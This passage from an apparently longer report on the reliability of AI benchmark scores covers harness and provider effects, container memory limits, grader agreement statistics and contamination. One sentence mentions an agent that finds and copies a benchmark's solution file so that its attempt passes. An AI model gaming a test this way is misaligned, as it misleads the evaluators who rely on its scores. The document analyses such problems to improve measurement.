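| EleutherAI, lm-evaluation-harness | None | Think step by step; no answer format given | 0 |
| OpenAI, simple-evals | Depends on the model | Think step by step, then give the letter on the last line | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | None | Give the final answer as A, B, C or D | 1.0 |
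| Groq, openbench | "You are a helpful assistant." | Give the letter on the last line | 0.5 |

Differences in setup seem to have little effect on GPQA-Diamond scores. Epoch AI reports that the scores AI developers publish for this benchmark match those from independent runs. It also tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores between 74% and 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with a single setup varied about as much.

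With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about three points. The prompt is therefore unlikely to have a large effect, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of two or three points.

Earlier models reacted more strongly to wording. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models on GPQA-Diamond and two other benchmarks, using many versions of each prompt that differed in wording or layout but not in meaning. The models' score ranges often overlapped so much that the choice of prompt could change which model came first. Epoch AI also thinks that prompts used to matter more on simple benchmarks, before models were trained to reason at length. But the two experiments varied different things, so they don't prove that the newer models are the reason for the smaller effect.

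Harnesses matter much more when the model works as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Gaps of that size are far larger than the usual variation between identical runs. A weaker model may depend more on how well the harness presents its tools.

Evaluators can either run all models in the same plain harness or run each model in the product that suits it best, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Using the same harness makes the comparison fair but may show some models below their best. If each model runs in its own product, the score reflects both the model and the product.

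Teams don't always run the same items either. OpenAI reported scores for its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems, because it had trouble running the other 23 on its own systems. If a model solves 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it would solve.

Scores can also depend on which provider the evaluator uses, since many companies offer the same open model through their own servers. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, four times each, and every model's score varied with the provider. Some providers returned empty answers or cut them off early. Others allowed fewer tokens than they advertised, or refused requests that came in too quickly. When Epoch AI used Amazon's service through the reseller OpenRouter, the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason did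 not reach the model, so the low, medium and high levels all scored the same.

Epoch AI tried each failed request up to three times and then marked the item as wrong. In its regular evaluations, it normally fixes such errors before publishing a score, so a careful evaluator would see smaller gaps. A less careful one may not notice the errors, because an empty answer scores zero, just as a wrong one does. The problems were worse for the recently released GLM-4.6 than for the more established Qwen3, and evaluators are usually in the greatest hurry to test new models.

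Even the format of the requests can affect a score. Most providers accept OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which lets evaluators use the same code for every model. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, through its own interface than through this common format. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer format. Both companies want customers to use their own interfaces, but their figures show how an outside team can underestimate a model by using standard code.

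### How much memory an agent gets

Agents need a computer to work on, and teams differ in the computing resources they provide. Anthropic's engineers noticed this when their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, did not match the official leaderboard. They published their investigation in February 2026 as *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*.

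Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. The software that manages containers reserves an amount of memory for each one and shuts it down if it reaches a separate limit. Terminal-Bench recommends one amount of memory per task. Anthropic had used this amount as both the reservation and the limit, so a container was shut down as soon as its memory use rose above the recommendation, even for a moment. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. The company that hosts the official runs let containers exceed the recommendation for a while, so Anthropic's test was stricter even though it followed the published specification exactly.

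The engineers then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit at all, keeping the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same. Infrastructure errors fell with each looser setting, from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict one, a difference too large to explain by chance.

When agents had up to three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mainly prevented crashes. Errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate stayed within its normal variation because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. With no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points and the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, this would explain less than half of the gain. Most of the rest presumably came from agents that could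 now use methods that need a lot of memory.

One task, for example, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some agents begin by installing several large data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other agents write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The task therefore favors economical work when memory is tight and good use of large tools when it is plentiful. Evaluators may reasonably want to test either ability, but they should not compare scores from the two tests.

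The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Raising memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the reserved amount and the limit, and choose them so that scores at the two levels agree within the noise. Until that is common practice, it advises readers to be skeptical of leads under 3 points on agent leaderboards unless they know the setups matched.

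Pass rates also seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but Anthropic has not measured this. A developer can avoid the problem by reserving machines for its evaluations, but outside evaluators usually can't, which makes it harder for them to reproduce the developer's score.

### What independence adds

A second team within the same company could have found the parsing error in Singapore's test, but outsiders also have less to gain from a high score.

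A developer can publish an inflated score without being dishonest. Suppose its staff try ten equally good setups and publish the best result. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten will on average be 2.3 points above the mean. An outside team that runs the benchmark once will therefore score 2.3 points lower on average, even if both teams worked carefully. Repeating the published setup would reveal the inflation, because the average of the new runs would be closer to the mean.

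Developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond agree with independent ones, which suggests that this has done little damage there. Agent benchmarks leave far more room for it because a developer can choose the harness, tools, token limits and memory settings, all of which can change the score by more than chance does.

One remedy is *preregistration*, which means deciding on the experiments before seeing any results, so that a team cannot quietly try several setups and report only the best one. The three institutes discussed it after their pilot, along with rules for reporting negative results. NAAIMES now calls it best practice and wants evaluators to write and approve both the plan and a draft of the report before they start work on the model.

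The joint exercises contain fewer independent measurements than their lists of participants suggest, by the standard set out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Under that standard, evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. Adan and colleagues examined the role of all ten member institutes in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but according to the reports, the lead institute ran them, and the scoring used the lead's tools. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented run of its own in any of the exercises. The documents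 don't show whether the two countries wanted it that way.

If nine institutes study the output of one harness, they can catch many errors of interpretation and translation. But their agreement is only weak evidence that another harness would have given the same output.

Money and access can also compromise independence. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might end their access, even if nobody censors them. Such support is common in evaluation. For example, OpenRouter paid for the requests sent through its platform in Epoch AI's comparison of providers, though Epoch AI kept full editorial control and published faults it found on that platform.

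Outsiders also need to check that their own setup works. NAAIMES recommends a trial on a few items, and an investigation if the results are far from the developer's published score. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty provider or a low token limit, but it makes the outsider's result less independent. Teams will search for bugs when their score is surprisingly low but will probably stop looking once they get the score they expected, so errors that lower the score get corrected more often than errors that raise it. Singapore had good reason to check its 89.9%, since two other teams had scored higher. If a bug had instead raised its score from 90% to 96%, the three results would have agreed and nobody would have had a reason to look for an error.

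Evaluators can reduce this bias by reading a random sample of transcripts, including passes, whatever the score. NAAIMES advises reading failed and unusual attempts in particular. This is the best way to find cut-off answers and broken tools, but it can miss an agent that found and copied the solution file, because that attempt will be among the passes.

Official guidance is still at an early stage. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft guide from the US standards institute NIST in early 2026, said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". The NAAIMES document mainly covers question-and-answer tests and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to agents. After the network met in Seoul in July, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced that further guidance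 would focus particularly on agents, where the choice of harness alone can move a score by more than ten points.

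## Do different graders, or one grader twice, give the same marks?

A new harness usually changes both the model's answers and the way the software scores them. Marking saved answers again isolates the grader's part.

In the kitchen shop's unchanged repeat, 14 of the 200 outcomes changed, and either the model or the grader could be the cause. Suppose the shop sends the first run's replies to the same model grader again and six marks change. The grader then accounts for 6/14, or 43%, of the variance between runs, and the rest comes from the model writing different replies. This estimate is rough because so few marks changed, but the shop can make it without new answers from the model.

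### Three ways to measure agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items that two graders give the same mark. Suppose graders A and B mark the shop's 200 replies.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 152 | 12 | 164 |
| A fails | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

They agree on 152 + 28 = 180 replies, or 90%. But they would often agree even if they marked at random, because both pass most replies. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. A passes 82% of the replies and B passes 80%, so by chance both would pass 0.82 × 0.80 = 65.6% and both would fail 0.18 × 0.20 = 3.6%, which makes 69.2% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

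κ = (0.90 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692) = 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each grader passed 190 of the 200 replies but they never failed the same one, they would agree on 90% of the replies, yet kappa would be slightly below zero. Two graders who pass that many replies would agree about as often by chance. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses on a scale with several levels, and *Fleiss' kappa* handles more than two graders.

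The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) suits numerical marks. It is the share of the variance in the marks that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between graders or leftover noise. One version counts a consistent difference in strictness between graders as disagreement, and another ignores it. Suppose one grader gives four replies 5, 4, 3 and 2 points, and a stricter one gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their marks always differ by one point, so their percentage agreement is zero, but the ICC that ignores strictness is 1. The ICC that counts it is 0.77. Readers therefore need to know which statistic was used to interpret a published agreement figure.

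### GPT-4.1 marks the same answers 17 times

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a grader's repeatability. The test uses 500 coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark in which a model grader compares two models' answers to the same prompt. Yorke used the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini in all 17 runs. The grader was a pinned version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, and all the runs took place on one day in October 2026, so an unannounced change to the grader is unlikely to explain any differences.

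The grader compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order, because model graders can favor whichever answer comes first. Each time it chose one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. Yorke converted the verdicts to numbers from −2 to 2 and averaged the two for each pair. A positive average counts as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a loss, and zero as a tie. The score for the whole run goes from 0 to 100, where 50 means the two models are level.

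Yorke varied the grader's instructions in three ways. The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own or a version that put accuracy first. The grader either reasoned before its verdict or gave only the verdict label. The prompt either described the task as coding assistance or did not. Yorke ran each of the eight combinations twice and the default a third time.

The three default runs gave scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. On average, 21.2% of the prompts had a different outcome from one run to the next. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favor of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favor of o3-mini, so the changes almost cancelled out. If all 105 had gone in the same direction, the score would have moved by more than ten points, counting a tie as half a win.

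Most of the changes were between a tie and a win or loss. Only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Close calls changed most, since a small shift in one of the two verdicts is enough to turn a tie into a win. Yorke used a third run to measure how clear each preference was, to avoid identifying close calls from the same runs being compared. When the third run had a tie, 43.4% of outcomes changed between the other two runs, compared with only about 5% when it had a clear preference.

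The next table shows five of the eight setups.

| Setup | Average score | Outcomes that changed on an unchanged repeat | Outcomes that differed from the default setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: original criteria, reasoning first | 53.5 | 21.2% | n/a |
| Default plus coding description | 53.9 | 17.7% | 23.3% |
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 19.3% | 26.9% |
| Label only | 49.4 | 5.6% | 41.6% |
| Accuracy first, label only | 49.5 | 2.0% | 46.6% |

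The last column includes ordinary variation between runs, which Yorke removes by subtracting the average of the two setups' test-retest disagreement. For the accuracy-first criteria, that leaves 26.9 − 20.2 = 6.7 points, so about three quarters of the apparent effect of the new criteria would have shown up without them. For the coding description, only 3.8 points remain.

Asking the grader for only the label, without its reasoning, made it far more repeatable, presumably because two one-word verdicts have few ways to differ. But it also raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5% and lowered the score by four points. The label-only version of the original criteria dropped some other instructions too, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Yorke had no correct verdicts to compare with, and so can't say which setup is more accurate.

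In separate single runs from May, Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with other graders. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by only 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of the outcomes. Weighted kappa was 0.435 between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, 0.478 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini, and 0.549 between GPT-4.1 and Claude. It is fairer to compare these figures with 0.763, GPT-4.1's agreement with itself in October, than with 1. The other graders also ran with different settings, so the choice of model may not explain all of the disagreement.

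An error of one point can still change a model's rank on a leaderboard where scores are close. Yorke placed GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models using Arena-Hard's own scoring method. It ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three default runs, because several models near it scored within about two points of one another.

The 21.2% is probably high for a model grader, because Yorke deliberately chose two models with nearly equal scores, which produces many close calls. Each outcome also depends on two verdicts. Yorke cites a study by Ayyagari in which four graders marked the same material ten times at temperature zero and changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts.

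### How steady are other model graders?

Much of the other recent evidence comes from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. A team led by Zongrui Yang at the University of Auckland had models review each of 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions. According to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, the steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten reviews for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers.

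GPT-6 Sol gave 56.5% of papers the same score in all ten reviews, but this strict standard makes it look less steady than it is. If a paper's ten scores are not all the same, at least nine of the 45 possible pairs of reviews must differ. If no paper received more than two different scores, at most 25 pairs can differ, so the chance that two reviews of a randomly chosen paper give different scores is between about 9% and 24%. Voss argues that a reviewer who gives a paper 6 one week and 7 the next has failed at the most basic task. That is too harsh if the scores only help to sort papers into strong and weak, but it is fair if the cutoff for acceptance lies between 6 and 7.

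Other studies show that repeatability depends heavily on the model and on the form of the answer. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated 150 ICLR papers. The two steadiest changed their rating in only 5% and 6% of repeats, and both gave a rating without a written review, which fits Yorke's result for label-only verdicts. Among the language models, the average difference between two ratings of the same paper ranged from 0.12 to 0.81 points. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), each model reviewed ten papers ten times, and the standard deviations were about 0.5 to 1.24 points. In *PaperScorer* (2026), GPT-5.4 hardly varied when it received the same prompt again, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did vary. An evaluator therefore has to measure repeatability for the grader and prompt in use.

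Consistent marks on the parts of an answer don't guarantee a consistent overall grade. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open research problems, two models each graded the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 45 of them (86.5%) the same overall grade every time, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 30 (57.7%). But Claude was about five percentage points more consistent on the individual items in the marking scheme.

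One possible reason is how close submissions are to the pass mark. If one point flips, a submission that failed on several still fails, but one that passed or failed by a single point changes its grade. GPT-6 Astra was strict and passed no submission on both of the first two checks, so all its verdicts on everything after them were negative. The researchers chose it as their standard grader and took the majority of its four verdicts, but they also compared its marks with experts' criticisms.

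Averaging several runs reduces this kind of noise. If a single mark has an ICC of ρ, the average of k independent marks has an ICC of kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.417 for one model grader that repeated its own marking. By the formula, the average of five such marks would have an ICC of 0.78. Averaging does not correct a grader's tendency to be too generous.

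### Different model graders often agree on the order but not the level

Two graders can give a similar average, similar marks for each paper or a similar ranking. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) points out that evidence for one of these kinds of agreement doesn't establish the others.

In *OPOR-Bench*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had five models write reports on crises such as floods and industrial accidents. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then graded the same reports on a five-point scale. DeepSeek-V3 gave an average of 4.02 and GPT-4o gave 3.62, but both ranked the five models in the same order when the models wrote each report in one go. When the models wrote section by section, the two graders disagreed only on the order of the top two.

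On the section-by-section reports, DeepSeek-V3 gave the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, an average of 3.88, while GPT-4o gave the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 3.67. Anyone who compared these two published averages without noticing that the graders differed would have picked the weaker model. The result of a rule such as "release if the average is at least 3.8" would also have depended on the grader, since every model passed with DeepSeek-V3 and none passed with GPT-4o.

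The two graders agreed on the order of the models even though one was poor at judging individual reports. GPT-4o's marks had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with those of human experts. For DeepSeek-V3's marks, the figure was only 0.13 on the questions about public opinion, which is close to no relationship. Each model's average covers hundreds of reports, so errors on single reports largely cancel, as the changes in Yorke's verdicts did.

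Graders also agreed well in *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026), a study in which five models tutored a simulated mathematics student with a specific misunderstanding. After the lesson, the student tried a new problem and a grader decided whether it had succeeded. Three model graders from different companies marked the same 2,250 dialogues and found success rates of 81.3%, 78.2% and 75.4%. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.85, and their rankings of the tutors differed only in the order of the top two. A fourth grader, GPT-5.4, came within 2.8 points of GPT-5 mini after the researchers aligned the context given to both.

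The definition of success affected the results much more than the choice of grading model. A simple program that looked for the exact answer found a success rate of only 42.1% on the same dialogues. In 949 of them, the program recorded a failure and GPT-5 mini a success. About a quarter of these contained the right number in a form the program missed, such as a different notation. In the other three quarters, GPT-5 mini gave credit for a paraphrase or for sound reasoning. The program also ranked a different tutor first, and it is the worst of the graders for assessing understanding.

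Graders sometimes differ both in how high they mark and in how they rank the items. The six reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* gave the same 150 papers average ratings between 3.95 and 8.43. Three of them rated at least 96% of the papers as "weak accept" or better, though ICLR accepted 27.4% of its submissions that year. The rank correlations between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Each rank depends on the rating of a single paper, so errors don't cancel as they would in an average over hundreds of items. Overall quality is also a vaguer standard than whether a student solved a problem.

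Graders can agree closely even on scientific papers when they have a clear standard. For *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers inserted errors into papers and kept a list of them. Three model graders then only had to check whether a review had spotted each error on the list, and the correlation between any two graders was 0.90 to 0.93.

Changing the wording of the question can also help. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested whether two models could tell accepted ICLR papers from rejected ones. Their ordinary ratings were no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51. Their percentiles, which place a paper relative to others, raised the AUCs to 0.66 and 0.72.

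High agreement between model graders may also come from shared habits, such as overrating fluent writing. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), the scores GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 60 papers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other, but the correlation with human reviewers' scores was only 0.26 for GPT and 0.12 for Claude. Although the sample is small, the result is a reason not to treat a second model's approval as independent confirmation.

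### People disagree too

Human reviewers agree with each other even less than these models do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports a correlation of 0.18 between two reviewers' scores across all ICLR 2026 papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses the reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When one reviewer preferred one of two papers, an independent reviewer had the same preference 61.0% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%, so this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.22.

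Whole committees do somewhat better. *APRES* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which the NeurIPS conference had two committees decide on the same papers. They disagreed on 23% of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the process had run again. Both figures would hold if each committee accepted about 23% of the papers, because each would then have accepted 11.5% that the other rejected, which is half of its acceptances. At that rate, the committees would agree on 65% of the papers by chance, so their 77% agreement is a kappa of only 0.35.

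People agree much better when they share detailed criteria. The three experts in Yu and colleagues' study had designed the marking scheme themselves and practiced using it together beforehand. On factual questions, such as whether a report gave the right causes, their ICCs were mostly between 0.84 and 0.89, which is good by common guidelines. Despite their preparation, they agreed less on whether the report's suggestions were relevant, feasible or innovative, with ICCs of 0.62 to 0.68, which is moderate.

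These figures come from comparing different people's marks. A single person may also mark the same answer differently a month later, though someone who remembers the first mark may repeat it.

Because people disagree, a model grader can't match all of them, so researchers often compare how well it agrees with people to how well people agree with one another. In *PaperCritic* (2026), three experts rated 226 points from reviews of seven papers. Their agreement with one another was 0.597, and a model's agreement with them was 0.624. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* compared single reviewers with the average of two others on 99 papers. The correlation with that average was 0.44 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.23 for a human reviewer, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true difference could be about zero.

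In the tutoring study, the kappa between pairs of human annotators was 0.51 to 0.55, but between the model graders and the majority of three annotators it was 0.74 to 0.91. The models could agree with the majority better than the annotators agreed with each other because a majority vote removes many individual mistakes. Suppose each of three people is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, independently of the others. Any two of them agree on 82% of the items, but the majority is right on 97%, so a grader that made no mistakes would match the majority on 97%. Evaluators who validate a model grader against one person's marks will underestimate it, because that person's mistakes count against the model.

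### When disagreement is information

Some questions may have no single correct mark, in which case disagreement between graders isn't necessarily error. *HistoRAG* (Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, 2026) argues this for historical research. It presents a system that searches 102,189 articles from the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, in which a model grader judges how relevant each article is. The paper argues that relevance in history depends on what the researcher wants to know. A 1965 article about office computers may be central to a study of unemployment but useless for a study of industrial design, so two historians could mark it differently and both be right. The system therefore shows the grader's reasons so that a historian can dispute them.

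The shop example shows this on a small scale. One member of staff may pass the reply that offers the kettle customer store credit, because it is kind and costs little, while another fails it because the policy doesn't mention store credit. A third person's vote would settle the mark but hide the gap in the policy. It is more useful to decide whether employees may offer credit and add the decision to the note.

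This argument doesn't excuse every disagreement. When GPT-4.1 gives a different verdict on the same answers with the same instructions an hour later, a difference in point of view can't explain the change. But Yorke points out that repeats alone can't show whether an unstable prompt is ambiguous or the grader is erratic on it. Running several graders, each more than once, helps separate these explanations. If each grader is consistent but they disagree with each other, they are probably applying different standards, and somebody should review the criteria. If every grader is inconsistent on the same items, those items are probably close calls. If only one grader is inconsistent, the problem is more likely to be that grader.

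### Which uses survive unstable marks?

Comparisons of two systems' average marks are fairly reliable even when single marks vary. Random errors cancel over many items, and a grader that is equally strict with both systems doesn't affect the difference between them. The same grader must mark both systems with the same instructions, and the difference between them must be larger than the difference between unchanged repeats. If the grader prefers one system's style, the comparison is biased, and repeating it won't reveal the bias. Yu and colleagues found that models favor their own work only slightly, if at all. DeepSeek-V3 marked its own reports 0.03 points higher and GPT-4o marked its own 0.02 points lower. Exact ranks on a leaderboard are much less reliable than comparisons of averages. So are fixed pass marks once the grader changes, including when a provider retires the grading model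 and the evaluator has to adopt its successor.

Averaging can't cancel out changes in individual marks. Developers use verdicts such as "answer A is better" as *preference labels* to train other models. With GPT-4.1's default setup, about a fifth of these labels would change in a second run. Few would be reversed, and most would change to or from a tie. A developer who drops the ties would therefore get few contradictory labels, but a noticeably different set of prompts each time. Yorke recommends that anyone who relies on individual verdicts repeat every setup they use and report how many outcomes change, because the rate can differ widely between setups, such as 21.2% for the default and 2.0% for another.

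Safety flags have the same weakness, with worse consequences. If a grader misses a particular harmful answer in 20% of readings, reading it three times and acting on any flag cuts the chance of missing it to less than 1%, provided the readings are independent. But three readings also raise a harmless answer's chance of a false alarm from 2% to about 6%, which can add many false alarms because most answers are harmless. How many readings are worthwhile is part of the wider choice between more repeats, more graders and more items.

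A *regression alert* warns developers that a model now scores worse on an item it used to do well on. If a team had set up such alerts for GPT-4.1 mini on Yorke's prompts, it would have received 49 between the first two default runs, although the model's answers were identical character for character.

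## What does a run on new or corrected data show?

Rerunning a model or marking its answers again doesn't change the test items. Even a thousand runs on the kitchen shop's 200 emails wouldn't show how the model handles other emails, or reveal a fault that affects every run in the same way. For instance, the model may have seen an item and its answer in training, or the answer recorded as correct may be wrong.

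Repeated runs can at best identify items that deserve a closer look. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. The runs could not show whether the model or the test was at fault. At least six software engineers then reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 16% of the whole benchmark. In one case, the tests call a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails every time.

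The shop's data can change in four ways. The staff can draw another 200 emails from the archive by the same rule, correct the notes on the emails they already have, or replace some of the emails every few months. Customers can also start writing about different things, so that the unchanged test set resembles the real work less.

### A new sample from an old recipe

The best-known study of fresh samples predates large language models. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s, and researchers had been tuning their models on the same test pictures for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the original procedure. They collected 10,000 photographs from the same website, Flickr, and about the same period, and crowdworkers checked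 them under the original instructions. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

Every model scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's score fell from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 images, random sampling could explain only about one point of the drop. Either the models had become too well adapted to the old test images, or the new images were harder.

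The newer, better models tended to lose fewer points on the new test sets than the older ones. A one-point lead on the old test grew to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set. If adaptation to the old test had caused the losses, newer models should have lost more, because their designers had had longer to tune them to it. Recht and colleagues therefore think the new pictures were harder, although they could not rule out that tuning had inflated all the scores by a similar amount.

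They also showed how easily a new test set can become harder by accident. Crowdworkers picked out the pictures that showed a given object, and some pictures got nearly everyone's vote while others got fewer. All the new pictures came from the same pool and had correct labels. Scores were 11.8 points lower than on the original set when the new set matched its estimated voting rates, but 2.1 points higher when the new set contained only the pictures with the most votes.

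Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did something similar for GSM8K, the school maths problems that the three safety institutes used. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from a language model, and kept them private. To check that the new problems were no harder, they asked people to pick out the one new problem from a set of five. People chose correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In a separate test, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones.

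The worst models scored 8 points lower on the new problems, while the best models of the time scored about the same on both sets. For a model that solves 80% of each set, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a drop of 2 points but would be unlikely to produce a drop of 8.

### Memorised items or harder items?

*Contamination* means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Harder new items should lower nearly every model's score, whereas contamination should lower only the scores of models that memorised the old items. Every model lost points on ImageNet, but only some did on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues also found that models with larger drops tended to assign higher probabilities to the text of the GSM8K problems, as one would expect if they had seen it. The link was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorisation probably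 explains only part of the drops. These models had also learned more than the old answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems.

Many newer benchmarks allow this comparison by publishing some items and keeping the rest private. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, ranked 47 model configurations in almost the same order on its public and private items, and no model did unusually well on the public ones. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models scored higher on the public tasks, and the difference (public score minus private score) ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points.

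A positive gap can mean only that the public half is easier. That would raise every model's gap, so comparing gaps between models is more informative. On MCP-Atlas, the average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models and 3.8 for open-source models. This difference could be a sign of contamination, but it could also arise because each company's models do badly on different tasks, and the paper treats it only as a reason to investigate. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, the 28 models by contrast scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the 30 public questions than on the 112 private ones. With only 30 public questions, a difference in difficulty of that size can easily arise by chance, and it could hide a small effect of contamination.

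Evaluators can also test models on items that didn't exist when the models were trained. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) run models on mathematics competitions as soon as the organisers release the problems. They found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, a competition whose problems had been online for some time. Later models may have trained on the problems, so the MathArena leaderboard marks any model that came out after the competition.

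New competitions also differ in difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on AIME 2025 but 58.1% on CMIMC 2025. Anyone who tested one model on AIME and its successor on CMIMC could mistake the harder exam for a worse model. Test sets that change over time generally have this problem, and running both models on the new items solves it.

Memorisation can sometimes be shown directly. In its SWE-bench audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models for up to 15 turns on each problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task text from memory. Contamination can also hide faults in a test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not specify. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of the software,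 but a repeat on the same data would make this look like a reliable success.

Testing on fresh items of the same type does not detect one form of score inflation. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes leaked items from *biased overtraining*, in which a developer trains a model heavily on the type of task in the test. A model trained on thousands of school maths problems might do equally well on GSM8K and GSM1k and still be worse at other reasoning than its score suggests. The evaluator has to change the type of task to detect this.

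### What changes when someone corrects the items

People and models had carefully reviewed Terminal-Bench 2.0, the set of command-line tasks in which memory limits affected the scores, before its release. Even so, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. They used AI agents to gather user reports, past attempts and the task files, and to suggest repairs, which the maintainers reviewed. In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests didn't match. For example, one test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, which the instructions didn't mention. Twelve tasks had broken because something outside them had changed, and eight had problems with their computing environment. Some tasks had more than one of these defects.

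The corrected version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, came out in May 2026. The next table shows how the repairs affected the average pass rate on six tasks.

| Task | Main parts repaired | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Tests | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instructions, environment, tests, resources | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | Tests | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | Instructions, memory | 15.0% | 66.7% |
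| sam-cell-seg | Instructions, tests | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| overfull-hbox | Reference solution | 53.3% | 36.7% |

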